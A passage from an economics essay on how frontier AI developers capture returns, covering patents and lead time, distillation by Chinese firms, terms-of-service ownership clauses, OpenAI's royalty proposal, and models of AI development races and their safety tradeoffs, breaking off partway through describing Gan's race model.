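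The scarcest complementary asset is computing capacity, and much of it belongs to other companies. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments keep capacity from competitors, but they also oblige Anthropic to pay a large part of its future income to the owners of chips and data centres, who could end up in the position General Electric held with scanners.

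### What surveys found about patents

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked senior research executives in more than 100 manufacturing industries how well patents and other methods protected the returns from new products and processes. The executives generally rated lead time, the period before others catch up, above patents. They rated secrecy above patents for processes but below patents for products, which a competitor can buy and take apart.

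*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. By then secrecy had joined lead time as one of the two protections that firms in most industries relied on most heavily, and they relied on patents least. Drugs are the best-known exception, because a competitor can make a molecule cheaply once someone else's trials have shown that it works. The biotech firm with the promising molecule therefore needs its patent far more than the seller of dental software needs a copyright.

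Lead time can protect a firm's returns even after competitors arrive. Earlier research cited by Levin and colleagues found that aircraft and semiconductor manufacturers protected their returns mainly through lead time and the learning curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a firm gains production experience. The first firm to start production has already lowered its costs this way when the second opens its factory. AI developers may have a similar advantage if, as OpenAI's Friar argues, revenue from one model pays for the computing behind the next.

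Even when firms did patent, they often did so for reasons other than keeping a product to themselves. Cohen and colleagues found that chemical companies commonly used patents to block substitutes. In telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, where one product contains many separate inventions, companies were much more likely to use patents to force rivals into negotiations. AI software looks more like the second group. If so, developers would use patents on parts of it mostly to bargain with rivals.

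The surveys suggest that a company with a good head start and well-kept secrets could do without copyright in its AI output, but the evidence is weaker than the consistent rankings imply. Levin and colleagues describe their data as informed opinions, and both teams surveyed manufacturers decades before AI agents existed. The firms also used all these methods together, so we can't infer from a low rating for patents what would have happened without them. Lead time was long partly because a competitor had to design a product and build a factory. A rival that can have an agent rebuild a program in a week faces much less delay.

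The difference between products and processes applies better to AI. A model on its developer's servers resembles a manufacturing process, which outsiders don't see, while its answers resemble products on sale. Based on the executives' ratings, secrecy would suit the weights, but it cannot protect an answer once a customer has it.

### What protects developers now

Customer relationships are probably the best-documented protection after computing capacity. PitchBook (2026) credits Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, with 54 percent of the corporate market for AI coding, and says it is embedded in the automated systems that companies use to test and release software. Replacing it would mean rebuilding part of those systems. PitchBook also reports a net revenue retention of 140 percent, which means that existing customers now spend 40 percent more than they did before. That figure includes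 Google and Amazon, which are also investors in Anthropic. PitchBook would lower its assessment considerably if the rate without them fell below 120 percent.

A lead in quality is less durable. In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 was 10.6 percentage points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. By the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, many users disliked Opus 4.8 and the model that followed it, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He considers Anthropic's 45 percent growth in that quarter disappointing and partly blames the models. Still, growing that much after its products had fallen behind suggests that Anthropic has some other hold on its customers, though a company can also grow while losing market share if the market is expanding quickly.

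The leading closed models face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. The gap in revenue is much wider. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group estimates annual recurring revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. ByteDance, the largest Chinese earner in the comparison, had about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion. The two American companies together earned roughly ten times as much as China's major models combined.

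Teece's theory would predict such a gap if the American companies hold the scarce assets. Chinese developers also charge less and give some models away, and political distrust keeps them out of many Western companies, which could also explain the gap. Revenue is also a poor measure of profit for firms that spend so much on computing.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on 26 October. US law requires a prospectus to disclose the main risks to the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk disclosures in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

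*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes a filing in which Anthropic warns that outsiders have tried to copy, distill, extract or reverse-engineer its models and may keep trying. Their methods include systematic queries through the interface that paying customers use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of their methods are permitted. It expects such copying to make its products less distinctive and to let competitors launch cheaper ones, possibly without its safety controls. It also describes its model weights as a valuable target for spies working for foreign states.

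Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code", and it worries that a badly behaved model could introduce flaws into it. Relying on AI to write code also weakens the company's copyright. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, argues that Anthropic may have no copyright in the leaked source code of Claude Code, because its engineers supplied only the design and the AI wrote the lines. The argument goes too far if engineers edited the code or arranged it creatively. In any case, someone who copies the program still needs a capable model to run behind it, so Anthropic can lose control of the code and still keep its more valuable asset, the model.

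Risk factors don't reliably show how likely a danger is, because lawyers include whatever might later prompt a shareholder to sue. Mowshowitz finds most of the document repetitive boilerplate, but it is more informative about strategy than about the likelihood of each risk. By his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with secure exclusive rights would have less reason to describe its future that way.

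### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is the main way competitors gain the value of a frontier model. A follower pays only to collect the outputs and train on them, without having to fund the research, failed experiments and training that produced the original model.

Developers lose value to competitors because they charge everyone roughly what an answer is worth to ordinary customers. A competitor can also use the answer as training material and would often be willing to pay more for it, but the developer cannot easily tell the two kinds of buyer apart. This is a version of the problem Arrow saw in any sale of information.

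AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a large Alibaba model. Even at an assumed dollar each, the answers would cost only about $5,000. That figure is slightly misleading because it leaves out what Alibaba had already paid to train the capable model the team started from.

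Since then distillation has spread from academic experiments into industrial use in China. Companies sell software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the material. Beijing encourages the technique to make AI cheap enough for factories, although its documents do not tell companies to use American models. A distilled model cannot match all of its teacher's abilities, and training it still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

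In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models aggressively and on an industrial scale. American officials had already warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Both positions have some basis. Developers worldwide use distillation, and it is not illegal, but it can still break the terms under which a company bought a model's answers.

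The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement. The documents show that distillation is common, but measuring its share of the catch-up would require comparing Chinese models with versions trained without answers from American models. Both sides have an interest in their version, since American officials are defending limits on chip sales to China and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

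### Why copyright and contracts do little to stop it

Copyright is a poor remedy against a follower that trains its model on the answers of a developer's model. An answer that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright in the United States, and if it does, the owner is more likely to be the user who shaped it than the developer. The follower's model also learns general patterns from many answers and need not reproduce any of them. Finally, American developers have defended their own training on other people's books as fair use, so they would have to explain in court why training on their output is different. They could argue that a distilled model competes directly with the original, but authors make much the same complaint about AI-written books.

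Developers therefore turn to contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit training competing systems without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the developer can close the customer's account and sue for breach of contract.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a data company in Singapore opens an account with an American AI developer, collects a million answers and sells them to a developer in Hangzhou. If the American developer can identify the data company, it can sue. But the buyer in Hangzhou never accepted the terms, and neither did anyone who finds AI answers on a public website. A copyright would have been enforceable against all of them.

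Trade secret law helps a developer against someone who steals its model's weights, but it protects the model's answers much less because the developer gives them to customers. A developer can also protect its lead by revealing less in each answer or holding back its best model, though it loses some sales.

### When a head start is worth having

Where rights are weak, lead time replaces them as the source of the innovator's returns. The investment rule from Nordhaus's patent model can be adapted to show this. If *L* is the number of months before competitors catch up, *T* the number of months before the product is obsolete, *π* the monthly profit while nobody matches it and *s* the share of that profit the firm still earns afterwards, a successful product earns

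*π* × [*L* + *s* × (*T* − *L*)]

Complementary assets determine *s*. A firm with loyal customers and scarce computing capacity keeps more of its profit after competitors arrive.

A hypothetical model earns $1 billion a month in profit while it is ahead of competitors and becomes obsolete after 24 months. If it earns nothing once they catch up, a six-month lead is worth $6 billion, and each further month of lead adds $1 billion. If the developer instead keeps a quarter of that monthly profit after they catch up, the total rises to $10.5 billion, but each further month of lead adds only $750 million. A developer with strong customer relations therefore loses less when its lead shrinks by a month than one that depends entirely on having the best model.

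If the developer instead had a patent that somehow covered the model's abilities for all 24 months, it would earn $24 billion whether its nearest rival was a week or a year behind. Firms would then race only to be first. Without a patent, the developer's earnings depend on how long it stays ahead, so every month matters even after it has finished first. Interruptions can therefore reduce its earnings. In June 2026, as Zhou recounts, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended access for all customers until the government lifted them, while competitors could keep working.

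Fast imitation can undo this incentive. If competitors need one month to catch up instead of six, the model in the example earns $1 billion without complementary assets, which may not cover the cost of training it. A firm could then profit more by waiting to copy a competitor's model. In that case, weak rights would reduce investment at the frontier, as Arrow feared.

Releasing early also gives a developer less advantage when competitors learn from the release itself. If a rival works independently, the date it catches up doesn't depend on when the developer releases, so releasing a month earlier adds a month to the lead. But a rival that distills the developer's model, by training on its answers, can start only once the model is on sale. If distillation takes three months, the lead lasts three months whether the developer releases in March or April, though a March release brings in income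 sooner.

American developers face both kinds of rival, and how much they gain by hurrying depends partly on who is right about distillation. If Chinese companies have caught up mainly by copying, as Washington claims, releasing models faster does little to widen the gap, and protecting the models' answers would do more. If Chinese engineering explains most of the progress, those companies will keep advancing whatever American developers release, and every month of delay shortens the American lead.

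## How returns are divided between developers, deployers and users

Even a developer with a long lead has to agree with its customers on who keeps what, usually through its terms of service. On paper, these terms leave the output to the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer owns its outputs, and Anthropic assigns to the customer its own "right, title and interest (if any)" in them. OpenAI's business agreement uses almost the same words, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found the clause in the version dated 1 January 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) offer a little less, because Google states that it won't claim ownership of generated content but doesn't assign the customer any rights in it.

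### What the customer receives

The clause includes the words "if any" because a developer can transfer only rights that exist, and output without a human author has no copyright in the United States. The developer gives up any claim it may have to the output without promising that there are any rights to transfer. This protects the customer from a later ownership claim by the developer, but it doesn't help the customer stop anyone else from copying the output. If no human conceived the biotech firm's molecule, an assignment from the developer cannot make it patentable.

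Customers don't get exclusive rights to their output. OpenAI and Google both warn that other customers may receive the same or similar output. If two biotech firms receive the same molecule, the developer treats each as the owner of its output, and only a patent could give one the right to exclude the other.

The customer in these contracts is often the deployer. Anthropic counts responses to requests from the customer's own users as outputs, and assigns all outputs to the customer. So when the biotech firm uses a deployer's research software, the developer's rights in the molecule pass to the deployer. The deployer's contract with the firm determines whether those rights then pass to the firm. That contract could give the firm everything or reserve a royalty, so the firm should read it before paying for experiments.

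A customer who owns a model's output can also still break the contract by training a rival model on it. OpenAI's ban has exceptions only for tools that sort or classify data in-house and for customizing OpenAI's own models. Google has a similar ban. Anthropic's is broader, since without its approval a customer may not use the service "to build a competing product or service" of any kind.

All three companies limit how they use data from paying businesses. Anthropic may not train models on their content, OpenAI needs their explicit agreement, and Google does not use their prompts or responses to improve its products. People who use free services often provide data instead of money. Google uses material from its unpaid services to improve its technology, except in Europe, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Service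 Specific Terms* also describe a programme in which business customers can choose to switch on a setting that permits training on their data.

Feedback is an exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI may both use whatever customers tell them about the service without paying for it. If the biotech firm's chemist complains that the model keeps proposing molecules that don't dissolve, the developer may use what it learns to serve its other customers.

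### Reasoning traces and learned knowledge

Current models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and developers usually hide the full record of those steps, called a reasoning trace. Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, compares the trace to a consultant's notebook. The client hands over a confidential forecast and gets a one-sentence answer, while the consultant keeps the notebook of calculations. OpenAI's promises about ownership and training cover input and output, but Fish argues that a hidden trace may be neither. Anthropic charges customers for the full trace but returns it encrypted, so only Anthropic can read it.

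Fish runs a data company that had recently stopped using Anthropic, and he offers no evidence that either developer trains on customers' traces. Customers can also fairly argue that a trace counts as output, since OpenAI defines output as "output from the Services based on the Input". Even if it doesn't count, both developers owe their customers confidentiality, so facts that a customer supplied should stay protected when they reappear in a trace. Customers have the least protection for conclusions that the model reached itself, for example that a whole family of molecules is likely to be toxic, because they never disclosed those conclusions and may never see them.

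Deployers' software can accumulate more of this knowledge. *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet* (Brown, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI system for several years. The system learns which sources matter, how different departments use the same words and how the business works. When the company changes supplier, it gets back every document it uploaded, but perhaps not the connections the system learned. Brown, a lawyer, doubts that "ownership" is the right concept, since copyright does not cover facts and a machine may have made the connections. A customer can avoid the problem with a contract that requires the supplier to export the connections in a usable form. Without that requirement, leaving becomes more expensive each year, so the supplier can charge more.

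### OpenAI's royalty proposal

Under these standard terms, a developer earns only its access fee, however valuable the result. In January 2026 OpenAI began to talk about changing that. Friar's remark about sharing in the value created dates from 18 January. On a panel in Davos, Friar gave the example of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered" with OpenAI's technology, according to The Information.

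Many people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of its users' discoveries. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant partnerships that large organizations had shown interest in. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reported him as saying that OpenAI was not yet making such deals, and that it would negotiate any deal with a particular company, without affecting individual users.

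On 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could cover a drug company's costs of using its models and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. In Semafor the next day, Albergotti's *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (2026) compared the offer to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book. Albergotti argued that clinical trials are the bottleneck in medicine, and that drugs designed with AI do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval.

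Altman based his case on money as well as software. He said scientific discovery with AI would need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor in some projects. Anthropic has since sought the same kind of income more directly by buying Mithril, which already had a drug in development.

### Which party should own the result

Economists have a theory of ownership for cases like this, in which people must invest before anyone can write a complete contract. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define the owner of an asset as the party that decides how it is used when the contract doesn't specify. This power strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining, so the owner expects a larger share of the gains from its own investment and invests more, while the other party expects a smaller share and invests less. Hart and Moore (1990) extended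 the analysis to groups of people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. One of their conclusions was that someone who is indispensable to an asset should own it.

Ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment matters most and is hardest to write into a contract. If a court or auditor can verify an investment, the parties can agree in the contract to pay for it. An auditor can easily check the biotech firm's laboratory bills, but would struggle to verify its judgment in choosing a disease or its care in noticing an odd result in the mice.

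This supports the standard terms for ordinary use. A developer trains one model for millions of customers, so a stake in any single project would barely change how hard the developer works, while users' effort depends heavily on how much of the returns they can keep. The case for giving the developer a stake is stronger when it has to do demanding work for one customer.

Suppose a user can spend $60 million on a project with a 50 percent chance of producing a drug worth $200 million. The developer can raise the chance to 70 percent by spending $25 million to tune its model for the project. Leaving aside ordinary access fees, the project without tuning has an expected value of $100 million and a surplus of $40 million after costs. Tuning raises the expected value to $140 million and the surplus to $55 million, so it is worth doing.

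Now suppose that the developer's only reward is a royalty, a fraction *r* of the drug's value. Tuning raises its expected royalty by 0.2 × 200 × *r*, or 40*r*. To cover its costs it needs

40*r* ≥ 25, so *r* ≥ 62.5%

The user keeps the rest of the drug and has to recover its $60 million:

140 × (1 − *r*) ≥ 60, so *r* ≤ 57%

No royalty satisfies both. A user that knows the developer won't tune the model at a royalty of 57 percent won't agree to one that high. Without tuning, the user breaks even at 40 percent. Any lower royalty only moves money from the user to the developer and doesn't change the drug's chances.

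A payment at the start can solve the problem, and it can go in either direction.

| Deal | Does the developer tune the model? | User's expected profit ($ million) | Developer's expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | No | 40 | 0 |
| 30% royalty | No | 10 | 30 |
| 65% royalty | The user refuses, expecting to lose 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% royalty, and the developer pays $55 million of the user's costs | Yes | 44 | 11 |
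| No royalty, and the user pays $30 million for tuning | Yes, if the user can verify it | 50 | 5 |

If the user pays for the tuning in advance, it keeps all the returns from the drug and therefore its full incentive to work hard. But a developer paid in advance may tune the model badly, and the user may not find out until the trials fail. The user and developer could make the fee depend on a test, such as how well the tuned model predicts laboratory results that the user has withheld.

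If the developer pays, it becomes an investor, much as Altman suggested. It should pay the laboratories directly, because a user that keeps only 35 percent of the drug would do better to take the cash and drop the project. That small share also weakens the user's motive to do careful work that nobody can check. Free access to the model would not be enough, because most of the user's costs are for experiments, not computing, and the developer has to contribute at least $51 million for the user to expect the same $40 million it would without a deal.

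Albergotti's objection amounts to doubting the jump from 50 to 70 percent. If tuning raised the chance only to 55 percent, it would cost $25 million and add only $10 million of value, and no contract should pay for it. If the developer's models do improve a drug's chances in late trials, the comparison with Microsoft Word fails, because a word processor does not make one novel more likely to sell than another. Better late-stage results would be evidence of this, but they are years away.

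The user also faces hold-up, the risk that a partner demands a larger share after the other side has invested. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic may change its published prices or end the contract for any reason. Suppose the user has spent its $60 million and cannot finish without this particular model. If the developer then demands half of the untuned project's expected value, the user should agree, since $50 million is better than nothing. But the user would lose $10 million overall, and it would never have started the project if it had foreseen the demand.

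Competition between developers is the user's main protection. If moving to another model costs the user $5 million, the developer cannot extract more than about $5 million. The danger is greater for a user whose project depends on a specially tuned model, or on a knowledge layer like Brown's that the user cannot take to another developer. A developer that pays for tuning is also at risk, because the user can then threaten to drop the project unless the developer lowers the royalty.

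Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, studied a related problem in which one firm's invention makes another firm's possible. Much of the first invention's value may lie in what others build on it, so its inventor may not invest without a share of their profit. The later inventor also has to cover its costs. Green and Scotchmer found that the firms do best to agree on a licence before the later inventor spends its money, because it has less bargaining power afterwards. Even then, the first inventor rarely captures all the joint profit, so patents need to last longer when different firms make the two inventions than when one firm makes both.

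A frontier model is a first invention in this sense, but its developer can spread training costs over millions of customers through access fees, whereas a gene patent may have only a handful of commercial users. The developer needs a royalty from the drug only if those fees cannot cover its costs, or if it has to do special work, as in the example.

### Evidence from genes and invalid patents

Earlier research tools provide the best evidence on whether research would suffer if developers claimed a share of what others make with their models. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome between the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera. Celera used contracts to protect the genes it sequenced first. Companies paid for the data, while academics could use it for free if they accepted restrictions. The protection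 of each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, by 2003 at the latest.

Williams compared about 1,700 Celera genes with genes that had always been public, and also followed individual genes before and after Celera lost control of them. Celera's protection reduced later scientific research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 percent. Celera held the genes for two years at most, but the gap persisted for years after they became free to use.

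In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, by contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019) found no substantial effect of gene patents on later research or products, using either of two methods. Patented genes had attracted more research even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. The first method instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. The second used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so similar applications get different results partly by luck.

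*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) studies how later innovation changes when a court invalidates a patent. It uses the random assignment of judges to panels at the American appeals court for patents, where some judges invalidate patents more often than others. On average, invalidation increased citations from later patents by about 50 percent. The increase came from computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, with no measurable effect in drugs or chemicals. It was largest when a big company lost a patent and small firms could then build on the technology.

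Several differences help explain these results. Celera was the only source of its data and imposed its conditions before anyone could look at it. Gene patents, by contrast, are published, and their owners seldom pursued academic laboratories. Galasso and Schankerman studied patents worth taking to an appeals court, where the parties had already failed to agree on a licence, while Sampat and Williams studied ordinary applications. The studies also used different measures, including citations, research papers and tests on sale. Together, they suggest that rights over a tool do most harm where owners and users cannot easily strike a deal, especially when there is one large owner and many small users.

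Developers' terms of service are more like Celera's contracts than like gene patents. They control access to something that users cannot inspect, and a start-up has little chance of negotiating them. But today's users can choose among several developers or download an open-weight model, whereas Celera's customers had no alternative until the public project caught up. If one developer demanded a royalty, it would therefore probably reduce research less than Celera did, unless that developer were far ahead. None of the three studies measured whether the owner would have created the tool without the right, so they cover only one side of the bargain that Green and Scotchmer describe.

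### Payment for training data

The people who write what models learn from come even earlier in the chain. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows how giving them strong rights could get them a smaller share of the returns than expected. In the paper's model, creators own their work and the AI firm has to buy it. The firm sets a price for each creator, and the creators then decide how much effort to put in.

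Suppose a creator's work is unlike anyone else's, and each unit of effort adds $100 to an AI firm's revenue. The first unit costs the creator $1, and each further unit costs $1 more than the last. Effort is worth supplying up to the 100th unit, which costs as much as it adds. But if the firm offers a price of *p* dollars per unit, the creator supplies *p* units and the firm earns (100 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest at a price of $50. The creator therefore supplies 50 units, half the best amount. The creator's legal right is secure, so the shortfall comes entirely from the firm's power to set the price.

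Creators whose work resembles everyone else's lose less. In a large crowd of similar creators, effort falls only to about 79 percent of the best level, and that level is already low because their work is largely redundant. Dai and colleagues call this difference between original and ordinary creators the originality penalty. It does not mean that original creators are paid less per unit.

In a second version of the model, the damage grows over time. As AI improves, ordinary creators come to rely on it, so their work becomes more alike and less valuable for training. If the firm pays everyone the same price, that price stays low and original creators leave. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a firm would not lose them in this way if it could recognize original work and pay more for it.

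The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays extra for originality. In the model, this restores the best level of effort, but the intermediary has to know how much each creator contributes, which no existing organization does. The model also makes the strong assumption that there is only one buyer. If several developers compete for the same archive, its owner can use their rival offers to negotiate a better price, and the shortfall should shrink. In the opposite case, where AI firms can take creators' work for free, the model predicts that creators make no effort at all. That is too pessimistic, because writers also earn money from readers. In real markets, as in the model, a right is worth only as much as its owner's bargaining position allows, and this is equally true for a small user facing a large developer.

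### When developers compete with their customers

A developer that cannot agree on a fair share with its customers can do their work itself. In the worked example, buying the customer solves the problem. As the sole owner, the developer bears both costs and receives the drug's full value, so it will pay for the tuning. But the customer expects to make $40 million without any help and will not sell for less, which leaves the developer at most $15 million of the $55 million surplus. A purchase also turns the seller from an owner into an employee, who may put less effort into the judgments that made the project promising.

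If the developer starts its own project instead of buying one, it can keep the full $55 million, but it must match what the user brought. Mithril's progress with a single employee suggests this has become easier in early drug research. It is harder in the later stages, because large trials, regulatory experience and sales forces are scarce and belong to the big drug companies. A developer is therefore most likely to enter where its model does most of the valuable work and it can rent the rest. Software fits well, and Anthropic already sells Claude Code alongside the model that other coding products run on.

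The example leaves out what a developer may lose by competing with its customers. A drug company that sees its AI supplier developing drugs may stop sharing data with it or switch to another developer. The ban on training helps reassure customers, but it doesn't stop a developer from noticing which kinds of work are growing fastest. A developer risks more by entering an industry that pays it large access fees, so entry looks better when those fees are small compared with its customers' profits.

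This choice affects the contest prize, which is the part of an industry's value that goes to whoever wins the race. If developers only sell access, the winner can charge a premium no larger than the value of its model's advantage over the next best one, and it loses that premium when rivals catch up. If the winner can use the model in its own businesses, it may turn a short lead into lasting gains. For example, six months with the best drug-research model could be enough to file patents on many molecules, provided that human scientists conceived them, and each patent would last 20 years from filing. A rival that caught up in the seventh month could no longer claim those molecules.

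The prize grows in this way only where a developer can lock in the gains from being early, through patents or customers who find it hard to leave. Elsewhere, other developers would soon enter the same market and compete the profits away. Even then, a developer's entry threatens deployers. Anthropic's ban covers competing products as well as competing models, so each new market it enters could add to what its customers may not build with Claude.

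## How the size of the reward changes the speed of the race

A developer that can turn a short lead into patents and lasting customers has more to gain from winning. Economic models of races only partly support the idea that a larger prize makes firms hurry. The effect depends on which part of the reward grows and on what firms give up to go faster.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled identical firms competing for one prize, such as a patent on a drug. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and this buys it a constant chance of success from then on. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's expected profit is

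*W* × *h* / (*h* + *a* + *r*) − *x*

where *W* is the value of the prize on the day a firm wins it, *x* the firm's research spending, *h* the yearly rate of success which that spending buys, *a* the combined rate of all its rivals and *r* the yearly interest rate. The fraction is less than one because a rival may finish first and because money that arrives later is worth less.

Suppose the prize is $1 billion and the interest rate is 5 percent. A research team costs $150 million and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it takes five years on average. A firm without rivals would hire one team and expect a profit of $650 million. A second team would cost another $150 million but raise the firm's expected winnings by only $89 million, from $800 million to $889 million.

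Now suppose two firms compete, each with one team. If one hires a second team, its expected winnings rise from $444 million to $615 million, which more than covers the team's cost. But $137 million of that $171 million gain comes out of the other firm's expected winnings, and only $34 million comes from earlier discovery. The other firm then profits from hiring a second team too. With four teams, the average wait for the discovery is 15 months, compared with five years for one team, and the two firms together expect a profit of $341 million, about half of what a single owner would expect.

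If the prize were only $500 million, each firm would stop at one team and the average wait would be 30 months. In this kind of race, the absolute size of the reward determines how much firms invest and therefore how fast they go.

Loury showed that each firm invests more than is best for society and that too many firms enter. Loury also found that as more rivals join, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research year by year and stop once somebody wins. They found that each firm then spends more when rivals join.

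Faster research can be good for society, because a winner rarely collects everything its invention is worth to customers. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the pace of competing firms with the pace that would be best for society. Rivalry pushes firms to go too fast, while losing part of the value to customers gives firms too little reason to invest. Either effect can be larger, so firms may move too fast or too slowly.

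These early models also leave out experience. Doraszelski (2003) calls the races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde memoryless because a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success. AI developers, however, build on their earlier models. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied a race in which experience accumulates. If both firms would lose money by continuing until one of them succeeds, even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out. A larger prize can make it profitable for both to continue, which keeps the follower in the race as well as raising spending.

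### Owning the prospect before the race

The legal scholar Edmund Kitch (1977) argued in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* that an exclusive right can end a race if the law grants it early enough. He compared patents to mining claims in the American West. A prospector who found signs of ore could claim the surrounding land before anyone knew how much was there, then dig at his own pace because no one else could take the ore. A broad patent on an early invention lets its owner set the pace in the same way. The owner can also license other firms to work on different improvements so that they don't duplicate research. In the example above, the owner of such a patent would hire one team instead of four.

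But firms may then race for the claim. Yoram Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) describes this problem. Suppose an invention costs $100 million whenever a firm makes it, and the yearly profit from it grows by 5 percent a year as its market grows. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a firm with no rivals should wait until the yearly profit reaches $10 million, enough to pay the interest on the cost. The invention is then worth $200 million, a gain of $100 million. A firm with rivals cannot wait, because whoever moves first gets all the future income. Firms will try to get ahead of each other until no gain is left, which happens when the yearly profit is only $5 million and the invention is worth exactly what it costs. The invention therefore arrives about 14 years earlier than it would without rivals.

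Whether a broad right granted early in research slows a race depends on how much work a firm must do to claim it. If a firm can claim it by chance or with little work, firms waste little in racing for the claim, and the owner can take its time afterwards. If a valid claim requires most of the research, the right only makes the race happen earlier.

AI could make patents easier to obtain in drug research, where one firm's agents can propose thousands of molecules in a month. The rule that a human must conceive a patented invention limits this, at least in theory. The law offers no comparable exclusive right for frontier models. A developer may patent a training method but not the ability to write software or do research, so no owner can order the others to slow down.

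### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) contains the first such model published for AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the main version of that model. Each developer has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

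Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer and a disaster is worth 0. Seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the winner chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second developer. With a lead of 0.3, the winner is 75 percent safe when *e* is 0.4, but only 30 percent safe when *e* is 1. More competitors make the race more dangerous because the lead is usually smaller. If *e* is 1 and even the most capable developer has only half the capability that full safety would use up, the average risk of disaster is 83 percent with two developers and 92 percent with five.

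The size of the prize does not affect speed here, unlike in the patent race, where halving the prize halved the speed. Doubling the value of every outcome leaves each developer with the same choice, because the only drawback of speed is danger, and the prize at risk has also doubled. Speed depends instead on the gap between winning and losing.

### Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster developers would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing capacity into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

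More research brings the finish closer but leaves less time to learn how to make powerful models safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them hoped to earn. Developer *n* tries to maximize

*U*ₙ = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*r* × *T*ₙ) × (*Π* × *p*ₙ + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where *H* is the danger that builds up over the race, averaged across developers. The second discounts later income, where *T*ₙ is the month in which the developer finishes and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The third is the developer's expected earnings, where *B* is the value of the business it keeps no matter who wins, *Π* is the contest prize, which only the winner gets, and *p*ₙ is the developer's chance of winning it.

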